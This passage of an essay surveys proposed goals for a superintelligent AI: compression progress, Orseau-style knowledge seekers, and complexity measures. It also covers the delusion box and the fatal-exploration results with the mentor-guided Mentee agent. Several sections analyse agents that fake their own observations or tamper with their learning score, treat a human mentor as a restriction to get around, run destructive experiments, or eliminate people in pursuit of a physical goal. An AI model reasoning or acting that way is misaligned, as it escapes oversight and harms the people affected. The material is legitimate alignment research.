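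Looks thinks the problem remains for a simpler reason. Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, and such an agent can't run the search program. Until it receives the key, its best description of the zeros is a million bits long.

### An agent that foresees the trick

An agent clever enough to build the device would know what the device does. If it knows that the data are encrypted zeros, it lacks only the key, and learning a 256-bit number is a very small discovery. Information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces an agent's uncertainty, would be at most 256 bits per round for an agent that could reason without limits.

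But the agent could expect to make progress and still make it. An agent that has opened many red boxes knows that the next one will contain a learnable pattern, but it still has to open the box to learn that pattern. Schmidhuber's controller is supposed to predict where progress will come from and act on that prediction, so foresight alone doesn't remove the reward.

Whether it removes the reward for the encryption device depends on what p_old is. If p_old is a stored file, meaning a particular program that reproduces the history, the file takes up a million bits before the key arrives and a few hundred afterwards, so the reward remains even if the agent was certain that this would happen. But p_old could also be a general procedure for compressing whatever the agent has seen. An agent that knows the trick would already have a procedure that looks for keys and decrypts earlier data with them.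 Its old and new procedures would compress the history equally well once the key was part of it, so the reward would be zero.

Schmidhuber's 2008 formula fits the stored-file definition better, because it scores a compressor by the length of the program that reproduces the history. A designer could improve on this by using the other definition, which would stop rewarding the agent for any device that reveals hidden information in a way the agent already understands.

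It probably wouldn't lead the agent back to art and science, though. The agent would now want data whose patterns it can't yet find but can quickly learn to find. It might get such data from a machine that makes an endless variety of unfamiliar puzzles, neither too easy nor too hard. This is closer to what people mean by learning, but it doesn't require the outside world or anyone in it.

### Limiting which data count

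Looks's solution is to weight the data, so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence would earn no reward, while compressing books or pictures of human faces would earn some. He admits that this is less elegant than Schmidhuber's principle but thinks it may be more practical.

He believes that people work this way too, caring far more about progress in understanding faces and relationships than about progress in general. He thinks even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience. He adds that people value immediate rewards so highly that they easily spoil their own pleasures, and so prefer experiences that force them to take in new patterns gradually. If he is right, Schmidhuber's examples of artists and scientists are weak evidence about a pure maximizer of compression progress, because these people also care about what they are compressing.

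A maximizer would look for the data that scores best under the weights. When designers rule out one bad option, an AI tends to choose a similar one that they failed to rule out, which Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If pictures of faces count, a device could generate a million realistic faces from a short seed, show them to the agent, and then reveal the seed. Each face would seem to be a new person with their own details, but once the agent had the seed, it could compress them all into a few hundred bits plus the program that drew them.

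If the designer instead refused to count any data that the agent produced itself, this would exclude experiments, which give scientists much of their data. Schmidhuber also explicitly wants the agent to create data as well as find it. The designer would need a rule that counts data from a particle collider but not from an encryption device, and compression progress doesn't provide one.

Another option is to let a language model judge what is worth learning, since it has trained on a vast amount of human writing about what people find worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, discuss a framework called OMNI that does this. They accept that it has worked in practice but don't want to rely on it for general intelligence, because an AI may learn most from things that would teach a human little, and because human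 judgement may be a poor guide in fields humans haven't explored. A language model might well reject encrypted zeros as pointless, but it would be applying human standards, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber want an AI that can eventually go beyond them.

### Predicting future progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber mainly address a practical weakness in the theory. Compression progress measures what an agent has already learned, but an agent has to choose what to study before it starts. They therefore redefine interestingness as a forecast. In the slides for *Position*, a position-paper version of the work, they call it "the expected future compression progress under further engagement".

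They ask whether past progress on some data predicts more. An agent tries to describe the data with models of increasing complexity, measured in bits. Some models merely memorize. Each bit added to the model then saves one bit elsewhere, so the total description stays the same length. But when a model captures a real pattern, the total drops. Suppose the last drop came with a model of m bits, and the agent has since tried everything up to t bits without another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length, and they prove that the probability of any further drop is about

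2^−(t − m),

with a correction that depends on the logarithm of the length of the data. Roughly speaking, each further bit of fruitless search halves the chance of another breakthrough. Because of the correction, this is informative only when the stagnation is long compared with that logarithm. The size and number of the earlier breakthroughs hardly matter.

The result holds under two different assumptions about where the data come from. The length prior treats the data as if they were typed at random. The algorithmic prior treats them as the output of a randomly typed program, which makes simple patterns much more common. The expected size of a breakthrough depends on the prior. Suppose the agent's best description is 1,000 bits long and it has tried models of up to 200 bits. If another breakthrough exists, the agent can expect it to save only about 2 bits under the length prior but about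 400 under the algorithmic prior. A third assumption, the speed prior, favours data that a program can produce quickly. Under it, the agent should expect almost no further progress, because it would already have found a fast way to compress the data.

The proofs measure running time with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before halting. It grows so fast that most of the running times in the proofs are physically impossible, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments on three very simple kinds of computer. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps, which meant about 34 million programs on one kind and 2.3 billion on another. On all three, the more time had passed since the last breakthrough, the less progress remained on average. The results for the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

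They caution that the natural world may be different. Living things and the weather seem to have new patterns at every level, and for data like these a long record of discoveries may be a better guide than the date of the latest one.

The proofs don't answer the encryption objection, which concerns agents that can't try every key before the device reveals the right one. On the busy beaver timescale, trying all 10^77 keys takes almost no time, so an agent would break the cipher long before the device revealed the key. Looks found that agents with unlimited computing power escape the objection in the same way.

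The paper's practical advice may make the problem worse. An agent that sees encrypted zeros and has no reason to expect a key should soon give up on them as noise, so it is unlikely to fall into the trap by accident. But once the device has revealed a key or two, it becomes the source of the agent's most recent progress, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber advise studying the object that yielded progress most recently, all else being equal. They also compare knowing what kind of data one is dealing with to choosing a better prior. An agent that built the device itself would know from the start that every stream comes with a key.

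## What would an agent do that wanted only knowledge?

An agent that maximizes compression progress is rewarded for storing its data in fewer bits, whatever the data are about. A knowledge-seeking agent's only reward comes from finding out which of many possible worlds it lives in. The theory of knowledge-seeking agents grew out of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

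### From AIXI to a knowledge seeker

AIXI considers every world that a program could simulate, including worlds that involve chance. It gives each world a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the world's Kolmogorov complexity, so a world that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It then raises the weight of the worlds that best predicted that observation and reward, finds the plan with the highest expected reward across all the worlds, and takes that plan's first action. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute all the weights. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) stresses that AIXI and its relatives are models of rational behaviour, not practical designs.

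AIXI depends on someone or something else to supply its reward. In 2011 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau removed this dependence by replacing the reward with knowledge and keeping the rest of the design. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* places the agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that uses a similar list of worlds but takes no actions. The agent needs no teacher, and its only aim is to explore its world completely.

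This also removes a conflict that every reward seeker faces. AIXI, for example, must divide its time between collecting a reward it knows about and looking for a better one, while a knowledge seeker only has to explore.

### Surprise and information gain

Let w(ν) be the weight that the agent gives to a possible world ν, and let ν(e) be the probability of the next observation e if ν is the real world. The agent's own prediction is the weighted average

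ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e).

Orseau's 2011 paper defines what later authors call the Shannon agent, which looks for observations that it considered unlikely. Its utility is its surprise:

u = log₂(1/ξ(e)).

This works in a world without chance, where an agent that can't predict what comes next must be missing some fact. In a world with dice or static, the agent can go on being surprised long after it has learned everything there is to know. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore designed the Kullback–Leibler agent, or KL agent, whose utility is information gain:

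u = H(weights before e) − H(weights after e).

H is the entropy of the agent's weights. It is high when many worlds remain plausible and zero when the agent is certain which world is real.

The agent has to act before it knows what it will observe, so it maximizes the gain it expects. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, derives a simpler expression for this:

expected information gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ),

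where KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) · log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)).

The derivation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight of each world ν by ν(e)/ξ(e) when the agent observes e. We write both entropies as sums over the worlds, average over the possible observations, and compare each world's new weight with its old one. The old weight cancels inside the logarithm, leaving only ν(e)/ξ(e).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν‖ξ) measures how many more bits of surprise the agent should expect, if ν is the real world, than an agent that already knew ν was real. If all the plausible worlds make the same predictions about an experiment, every divergence is zero and the experiment has no value to the agent. The KL agent therefore looks for experiments about which its hypotheses make different predictions, as a scientist would.

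The two utilities differ by a single term:

expected surprise = expected noise + expected information gain.

Noise here means the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew which world was real. If nothing happens by chance, the noise is zero, so the Shannon agent and the KL agent want the same observations.

To see what happens when outcomes depend on chance, suppose an agent can flip any of three coins. It knows that coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. It knows that coin C lands heads 90% of the time.

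| Coin | Expected surprise, first flip | Expected information gain, first flip | Expected surprise, 1,000 flips | Expected information gain, 1,000 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fair | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| B: 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | about 470 bits | almost 1 bit |
| C: 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | about 469 bits | 0 bits |

On the first flip, the Shannon agent is indifferent between A and B, because it can't predict either coin better than chance. The KL agent wants B, because the flip gives it evidence about which way B leans. If B lands heads, the odds that it favours heads go from even to nine to one, and the entropy of the agent's weights falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The expected gain from a second flip is then only about 0.21 bits, and a tail would cancel the first gain by returning the agent to even odds. Once the agent is sure which way B leans,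 B is just like C, and further flips teach it almost nothing.

Over a thousand flips, the Shannon agent does best with coin A, even though it has nothing to learn about that coin. This is the noisy-TV problem again. The KL agent leaves A alone and learns all it can from B. Its gains add up to its initial entropy minus its remaining entropy, so it can never expect to gain more than its initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit for coin B. For the whole universe, the limit would be far larger, but still finite unless the agent's starting weights had infinite entropy.

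One reason Aslanides gives for studying these agents is that knowledge is an objective quantity, once the hypotheses and their starting weights are chosen. But how much an agent learns from an observation depends heavily on that choice. Suppose an agent is about to turn over a shuffled deck of 52 cards. It could have a single hypothesis, that someone shuffled the deck fairly, or a separate hypothesis for every possible order of the cards, all with equal weights. Its predictions would be the same either way. With the single hypothesis, it gains nothing by looking, since it is already certain of that hypothesis, but with the separate hypotheses it gains about 226 bits. Whoever writes the list of hypotheses therefore decides whether a fact counts as knowledge or as noise. A designer who wanted a superintelligence to care about the details of the world as well as its laws would have to include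 hypotheses that differ in what they predict about those details.

### Optimality in the long run

Theorists judge these agents by asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its prospects converge to those of an agent that starts from the same position with the same goal but already knows which world is real. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the difference between their prospects, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

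Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that both the Shannon agent and the KL agent pass the strong test in worlds without chance. The KL agent also achieves asymptotic optimality when there is chance. For an agent with a finite amount to learn, this means roughly that eventually no plan open to it would teach it much more. Orseau and colleagues show that the KL agent even learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI fails the test because it can decide that its current way of collecting reward is good enough and never look for a better one.

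The proofs assume that the real world is on the agent's list of possible worlds and that the agent can do calculations no physical computer could finish. They also set no deadline, so an agent could waste a billion years and still count as optimal. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap it can't escape also counts as optimal, because no other agent could do better from there.

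The KL agent also does not end up certain of everything. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and on Wednesday there will be another hypothesis about the following week. A very simple world model with few such exceptions will keep most of the probability, so the remaining doubt is small, but an agent that cares only about knowledge has no reason to ignore it.

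### Knowledge seekers in a maze

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared the agents in a 10-by-10 maze of tiles. One tile held a dispenser, which gave a reward on 75% of the steps an agent spent there. An agent could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, and it planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs and scored the knowledge seekers by how much of the maze they visited.

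The researchers first gave the agents a map and left them unsure only about where the dispenser was. Once an agent had found it, the payouts were the only thing it couldn't predict. The Shannon agent and the Square agent, a similar agent whose utility is −ξ(e), stayed on the dispenser to watch them. The KL agent had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze than the other two.

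The researchers then made the agents unsure about each tile separately, and the KL agent explored far more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser within 36 steps, walked on, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still learning from tiles it had already visited, because each visit improved its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward.

In Aslanides's earlier version of the experiments, one tile produced random observations and no reward. The Shannon and Square agents got stuck on it, while the KL agent explored normally. In the maze with a dispenser, the Shannon and Square agents collected more reward than an AIXI-style agent that was trying to collect it, and Aslanides couldn't explain why. Anyone who saw a Shannon agent sitting on the dispenser would naturally have concluded that it wanted the reward.

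These results agree with the theory but do not test it on anything like the real world. When the agents had a map, they chose among only 100 hypotheses, one for each tile, and the researchers made sure that one of them was true. The planner also required a maximum possible utility, but the Shannon agent's surprise has no upper limit, so the researchers had to set an arbitrary one. This may have made the Shannon agent look somewhat worse than it should.

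### The delusion box

An agent that can change its surroundings can also change what it sees. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. They ask what four kinds of agent would do with it.

A reward maximizer like AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. It will use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists, as long as the probability is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it could otherwise expect per step on a scale from 0 to 1. For r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

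An agent whose goal is to observe a particular event will use the box to show itself that event. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will have the box show it something monotonous.

A knowledge seeker gains little from the box. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the box will show, and it learns nothing about the outside world while the box is running. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He thought that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he wasn't completely sure.

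In Aslanides's maze, a reward maximizer gave in to the same temptation. He added a tile where the agent could alter itself so that every observation was maximally rewarding. An AIXI-style agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the tile was within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else from then on.

The delusion box also shows the difference between wanting knowledge and wanting to predict well. Orseau told Muehlhauser that a prediction seeker might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, because it could then predict perfectly, but that his knowledge seeker would place no value on doing so. Scott Alexander's AI that empties the solar system resembles a prediction seeker blinding itself with the box. By the same reasoning, a knowledge seeker would not empty the solar system merely to make prediction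 easier, since that would destroy things it could still learn from.

Ring and Orseau present most of their case as informal arguments, not proofs, and it leaves a knowledge seeker at least three ways to deceive itself:

- It could mistake noise for knowledge. Ring and Orseau's version of the goal shares the Shannon agent's weakness, and Orseau admitted to Muehlhauser that one could fairly call it self-delusion. The KL agent fixes this if it recognizes the noise as noise.
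- It could surprise itself with calculations. An ideal agent knows the result of every program it writes, but a real superintelligence would not. It could have the box run long computations and study the output. It would be learning something, but only about mathematics, and it could go on doing so without ever looking outside.
- It could tamper with its score. The delusion box alters what the agent observes. A real agent would also have some piece of hardware that recorded how much it had learned, and if it cared about that record, it could write in a higher number. An agent that really cared about knowledge would see no point in this, so the danger depends on which of the two its designers had managed to make it want.

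Ring and Orseau then allow the world to alter or delete the agent's own program. A reward maximizer with a delusion box now only has to stay able to use the box, so under the conditions they describe, it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is survival. A knowledge seeker also has to protect its program, and Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it more timid. But survival alone has no value to it, so it still has to explore and learn.

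Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended. That is a good reason if the designers' intention was good, but it is less reassuring to the people affected by the agent. A reward maximizer might do a lot of damage while securing its box, but it might then leave the world alone. A knowledge seeker, which Ring and Orseau describe as interested in every part of its environment, would not leave any part of the world alone until it had learned what it could from it.

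### Fatal exploration

Some experiments can't be repeated because they destroy the experimenter. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent which explores thoroughly enough to be asymptotically optimal will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, and they point out that a person with no means of harming themselves would have to be almost helpless.

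The theorem concerns agents that seek reward, and the proof runs as follows for the strong version of optimality:

1. Pick any course of action, such as pressing a red button. Suppose the agent has pressed it nine times.
2. Imagine a world identical to the real one in every respect, except that the tenth press brings the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this world out.
3. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do well in every computable world, including this one. It therefore can't stop at nine presses. The same argument applies to every other number, so it must go on pressing the button from time to time forever.
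4. If each press has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, the agent's luck must run out. With a chance of one in a thousand, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand presses and less than one in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand.

The theorem's main assumption is that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that had found one could stop exploring. It also requires that the opportunity for destruction keeps recurring.

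The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's own destruction. If an asymptotically optimal agent keeps getting recognizable chances to melt the ice caps, it will eventually melt them. This matters more to people living near such an agent than what happens to the agent.

A superintelligence needn't be asymptotically optimal, however. The standard is extreme because it requires an agent to keep testing possibilities that any sensible person would dismiss. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, so he didn't meet the standard.

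AIXI isn't either, and Cohen and colleagues consider its caution reasonable. They give an example with two actions. The first always gives half the maximum reward. The second gives nothing until some unknown moment and the full reward from then on, but that moment may never come. A Bayesian reward seeker that has tried the second action at step 100 and got nothing is about 99% sure that it will never give any reward. Trying again would lose the agent more reward than it could expect to gain, so it always takes the first action after that.

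A pure knowledge seeker would instead keep trying the second lever for as long as it had any doubt about what that lever does. It would learn nothing by pulling the first, because it already knows what would happen.

The theorem may not apply to this agent. The proof depends on the possibility of endless maximum reward, and an agent with a finite amount to learn can't expect endless knowledge. Orseau and colleagues also show that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since it could learn little inside one. But it can only avoid traps it has reason to expect, and it must weigh the danger against what it might learn.

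Suppose a patient knowledge seeker has 10,000 bits left to learn about the rest of the world. It also has a button that is equally likely to destroy it or to open a room containing another 1,000 bits. If it presses the button first, it can expect to learn 5,500 bits, which is half of 11,000. If it explores everything else first and then presses, it can expect 10,500. So it waits, and for a long time it looks careful. Once it has learned everything else, it presses the button, because being destroyed would no longer stop it from learning anything outside the room. It would likewise put off an experiment that destroyed something else until it had learned all it could from that thing intact, and then run it.

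BayesExp and Inq, two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, seek reward but explore the way a knowledge seeker does. The theorem's conclusion holds for both, whether or not the world contains a heaven. This suggests that a knowledge seeker's way of exploring is not safe in itself, though it is not a proof about pure knowledge seekers.

### Exploring under a mentor

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a mentor, who might be a human, and watches. It is more likely to do this the more information it expects to gain. The rest of the time it takes whatever action it expects to bring the most reward.

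Mentee provably ends up doing at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands control to its mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the correct ones about the world and about how its mentor acts, that it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and that it doesn't plan ever further ahead as it ages.

Mentee was also tested in another ten-by-ten maze, this time with traps that, once entered, gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

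Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still destroy itself, or something else, while pursuing reward in a situation that it wrongly believed it understood. They also note that a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action only because it is too complex or unfamiliar for the mentor to think of. A superintelligence would think of many such actions, and because its human mentors would never have tried them, it would have learned nothing from the mentors about the danger.

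Mentee isn't a knowledge seeker either, because it wants reward and uses information gain only to decide when to ask for help. An agent that wanted only knowledge would usually learn more by choosing its own experiments than by watching someone else's, so it would see the mentor as a hindrance. Designers could force it to defer anyway, but they would be relying on a restriction the agent had a reason to get around.

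## Which kind of complexity could be maximized, and what would it produce?

Unlike a knowledge seeker, a complexity maximizer is scored on the state of the world. It can't calculate that score until someone chooses a measure of complexity, and each measure is highest in a different world.

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both highest for noise, as the comparison of coin flips with library text showed. The highest-scoring arrangement of a planet would be something like a hot gas, since describing it fully would mean giving every particle's position and speed separately. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) points out in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that closed systems drift towards maximum entropy anyway and, without gravity, end up in a boring, uniform state that never changes. An AI with this goal would only speed up that process.

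A better measure would give low scores to a crystal and to a gas, and high scores to things that are neither so regular nor so random. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) compares several proposed measures and tests the simplest on a simulated cup of coffee.

### Cream in coffee

The simplest attempt is to blur an object before measuring its complexity. The apparent complexity of an object x is H(f(x)), where f is a smoothing function and H is entropy or an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. If we blur a picture of television static, we get an even grey, which takes very few bits to describe. A blurred picture of a forest takes more, because the trees are still visible.

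Aaronson and colleagues model a cup of coffee and cream as a square grid of cells, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps two neighbouring cells that hold different liquids. To estimate the entropy, they compress the grid with gzip and record the file size. To estimate the apparent complexity, they first replace each cell with the average of a small square around it, round the result to "mostly coffee", "mostly cream" or "mixed", and then compress the rounded grid.

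Entropy rose as the liquids mixed. Apparent complexity rose while the boundary between them grew ragged, then fell as the blurred picture turned an even brown. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the cup's width, and maximum entropy in proportion to the number of cells, so doubling the width doubled peak complexity and quadrupled maximum entropy. Complexity also took about four times as long to peak in a cup twice as wide.

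Aaronson and colleagues are cautious about this result because apparent complexity also rose and fell in a second version, where cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. Yet they could prove that it should have stayed low throughout. A short program can calculate the expected shade of every row from the size of the grid and the time elapsed, and a sufficiently blurred picture will almost certainly match those shades closely. The rise was probably a rounding artefact, since cells near the border between two categories flip back and forth at random. When the researchers used seven categories and smoothed out small differences within each row, the second version's curve flattened but the first version's still rose and fell.

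They take this as evidence, not proof, that the first cup really becomes complex, since gzip may have missed a much shorter description. They also concede that their measure relies on human perceptions of what is complex, because someone must choose which details to blur.

Instead of waiting for the liquids to mix, an optimizer could divide the cup into blocks somewhat larger than the blur and toss a coin to decide whether to fill each one with cream or coffee. Blurring would no longer remove the randomness, so the cup would score far higher than any pattern of tendrils. The best world for apparent complexity is therefore still random noise, but at a coarser scale.

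### Separating structure from noise

Sophistication is a measure of complexity that is meant to avoid choosing a blur. We describe a string in two parts, first a program that lists a set of strings and then the information needed to pick out the right one. We consider only programs for which the string is a typical member of the set and the two parts together are nearly as short as any description of the string can be. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest such program. A million coin flips have low sophistication because they are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which takes very little to specify. A million zeros also have low sophistication. Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed, similarly counts the bits needed to describe an object's regularities and leaves out its accidental details.

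Highly sophisticated strings exist, but they are hard to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no fixed system of mathematics can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit, often only a few thousand bits. Aaronson and colleagues also show that the output of a short program that uses random numbers almost certainly has low sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of strings the program could have produced.

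The argument about the coffee cup may also apply to everything else. If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple laws, a rainforest is a typical product of a short program, and so is anything a superintelligence could build. The AI would then have almost no reason to prefer one world to another.

That argument ignores how long the program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues restrict attention to programs that finish within a time limit T, and define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with this limit can extract from some data X. Among all such programs P that assign probabilities to the data, they find the one that minimizes

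|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of two quantities, its own length and the expected number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. For that program, the second quantity measures what still looks random in the data.

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity. Neither does the output of a good pseudorandom generator, because an observer without the seed can't find the short description in the time allowed. The device that encrypts zeros can't keep raising epiplexity either. Once the program includes the cipher, further rounds don't make it longer, however many keys the device reveals.

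Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule. Each row had 64 cells and started at random, and the model had to predict what it would look like after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the model soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, it learned nothing. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the model kept improving as it trained, so the epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

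This makes epiplexity a more plausible goal than the other measures so far, but it doesn't give an AI a reason to keep people. Rule 54 needs only a computer, and a superintelligence could search for rules that produce far more structure. Even arbitrary data might score well in practice. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity partly from how far a neural network's errors fall during training. If a network trained repeatedly on an enormous phone book of random names and numbers, it would gradually memorize the entries, and each memorized entry would seem to count as structure by this estimate.

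The designer also has to choose the time limit, T, because data that look random to one observer may have a clear pattern for another with more computing power. Setting T to match a human brain would not help humans survive, since T is only a number of steps and the formula doesn't require an observer with that limit to exist. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and they say it doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

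### Complexity as a long history

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett measures complexity by computing time instead of bits. An object's logical depth is roughly the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. Bennett's fuller definition, in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), also considers slightly longer programs. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Any quicker explanation of the object therefore relies on at least s bits of coincidence.

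A million zeros and a million coin flips are both shallow, because the shortest program that outputs either runs quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep, though nobody has proved it. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain without a long evolution, but an old rock may not be, because a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful past.

Bennett argues that depth is very unlikely to increase quickly. A flask of sterile broth won't produce bacteria by itself in any reasonable time. If we add a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria, but its depth hardly increases after the first one, because copying a deep object adds almost no depth.

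This would be bad for humans under a depth maximizer. Eight billion people share most of their evolutionary history, even though they are not copies of one another, and Bennett says that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a nontrivial past. He also wanted a definition that counts dead bodies, books and fossils as complex, since they too would be unlikely in a universe without self-organization. A depth maximizer could therefore preserve such objects without keeping any people alive.

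The AI might not need to preserve samples of life for long. Bennett sets no upper limit on an object's depth relative to its size, so a small object can hold the result of an enormously long calculation. The AI would look for a calculation that no shortcut could reproduce, run it for as long as possible, and protect the result. Matching the depth produced by billions of years of evolution might take a great deal of computing, and the AI would have some reason to keep the samples until it had done so. It would have less reason to leave the rest of the planet's matter alone, because it could use that matter to build the computer.

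### Functional information

Structure and history can both accumulate in things that do nothing. Functional information measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a particular job well. If F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do the job at least as well as this one, the functional information is

I = log₂(1/F).

If one RNA strand in a million binds to a certain molecule at least as tightly as a given strand does, that strand has about 20 bits of functional information. A random strand probably has very little, because most other strands bind about as tightly.

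In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Hazen and colleagues propose a law that functional information increases whenever many arrangements of a system undergo selection for some function. They think it applies to physical and symbolic systems as well as living ones. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) lists three ways such systems evolve: by staying stable, by adapting to disturbances, and by producing new arrangements that make the system more resilient.

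The number means nothing until the AI's designer names the function. *A new perspective on tumor progression* (2024) applies the same theory to cancer, where selection can favour whatever helps a tumour survive and grow, even when this kills the patient.

A designer could choose the function of supporting a happy human city, and the AI would then have good reason to keep such a city. But its concern for people would come entirely from the chosen function. If the function were instead holding as many paperclips as possible, an AI that maximized functional information would be a paperclip maximizer, because the arrangement with the most paperclips would be so rare that its functional information would be enormous.

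### Five worlds compared

The table applies these measures to equal amounts of matter in five arrangements. Nobody has made all of these measurements, so the entries are estimates based on the definitions. The computer runs a short program with no outside input, and its entries describe the contents of its memory.

| Measure | Perfect crystal | Gas | Rainforest | Human city | Computer on a long calculation |
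| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy or Kolmogorov complexity | very low | highest | in between | in between | very low |
| Apparent complexity | low | low | high | high | depends on the blur |
| Logical depth | low | low | high | high | eventually highest |
| Sophistication | low | low | low if physics is simple | low if physics is simple | low |
| Epiplexity | low | low | probably high | probably high | from almost none to very high |
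| Functional information | depends on the function | almost none for any function | depends on the function | depends on the function | depends on the function |

The computer's Kolmogorov complexity is very low because we can describe its memory by giving the program and the number of steps it has run. A city is full of accidental details that no short program would reproduce, so an AI maximizing Kolmogorov complexity would prefer the city to the computer. It would prefer the gas to both, because the gas has the highest Kolmogorov complexity of the three.

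The result is similar for apparent complexity. A city looks more intricate from a distance than a windowless data centre, but noise in large blocks would look more intricate than either.

A depth maximizer would eventually choose the computer. An epiplexity maximizer would probably choose the computer too, since it would also choose the program. A sophistication maximizer would have no clear reason to prefer either. A functional information maximizer would choose the city only if the designer picked a function that needs people. So none of these measures ranks living people above the computer unless it ranks noise above both or its definition already includes concern for people.

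### Tegmark's search for a physical goal

Tegmark reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of goals. He doubts that a goal stated in everyday words would stay well defined as an AI learned more about the world. His example is an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns that there are no souls, which makes its goal meaningless. He thinks that, of the goals we can write today, only those stated in purely physical terms are certain to stay well defined.

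Besides entropy, he lists five quantities that an AI could try to maximize and that probably have rigorous physical definitions:

- the share of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for how many future options remain open
- the AI's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which one theory equates with a quantity called integrated information

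Tegmark finds no reason to think any of these goals would guarantee humanity's survival. He argues that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with a precise physical goal could probably achieve that goal better by eliminating them.

He doesn't prove this, and his first quantity looks like an exception. An AI that maximized the amount of matter in human form would make humans. But it would need a definition of "human" in terms of particles, and it would have no reason to make their lives worth living or to leave them anything except other humans. Consciousness seems the most attractive quantity on the list, and maximizing it is close to Musk's hope of expanding consciousness. But Tegmark objects that ten billion people in unbearable suffering might score higher than nine billion happy ones.

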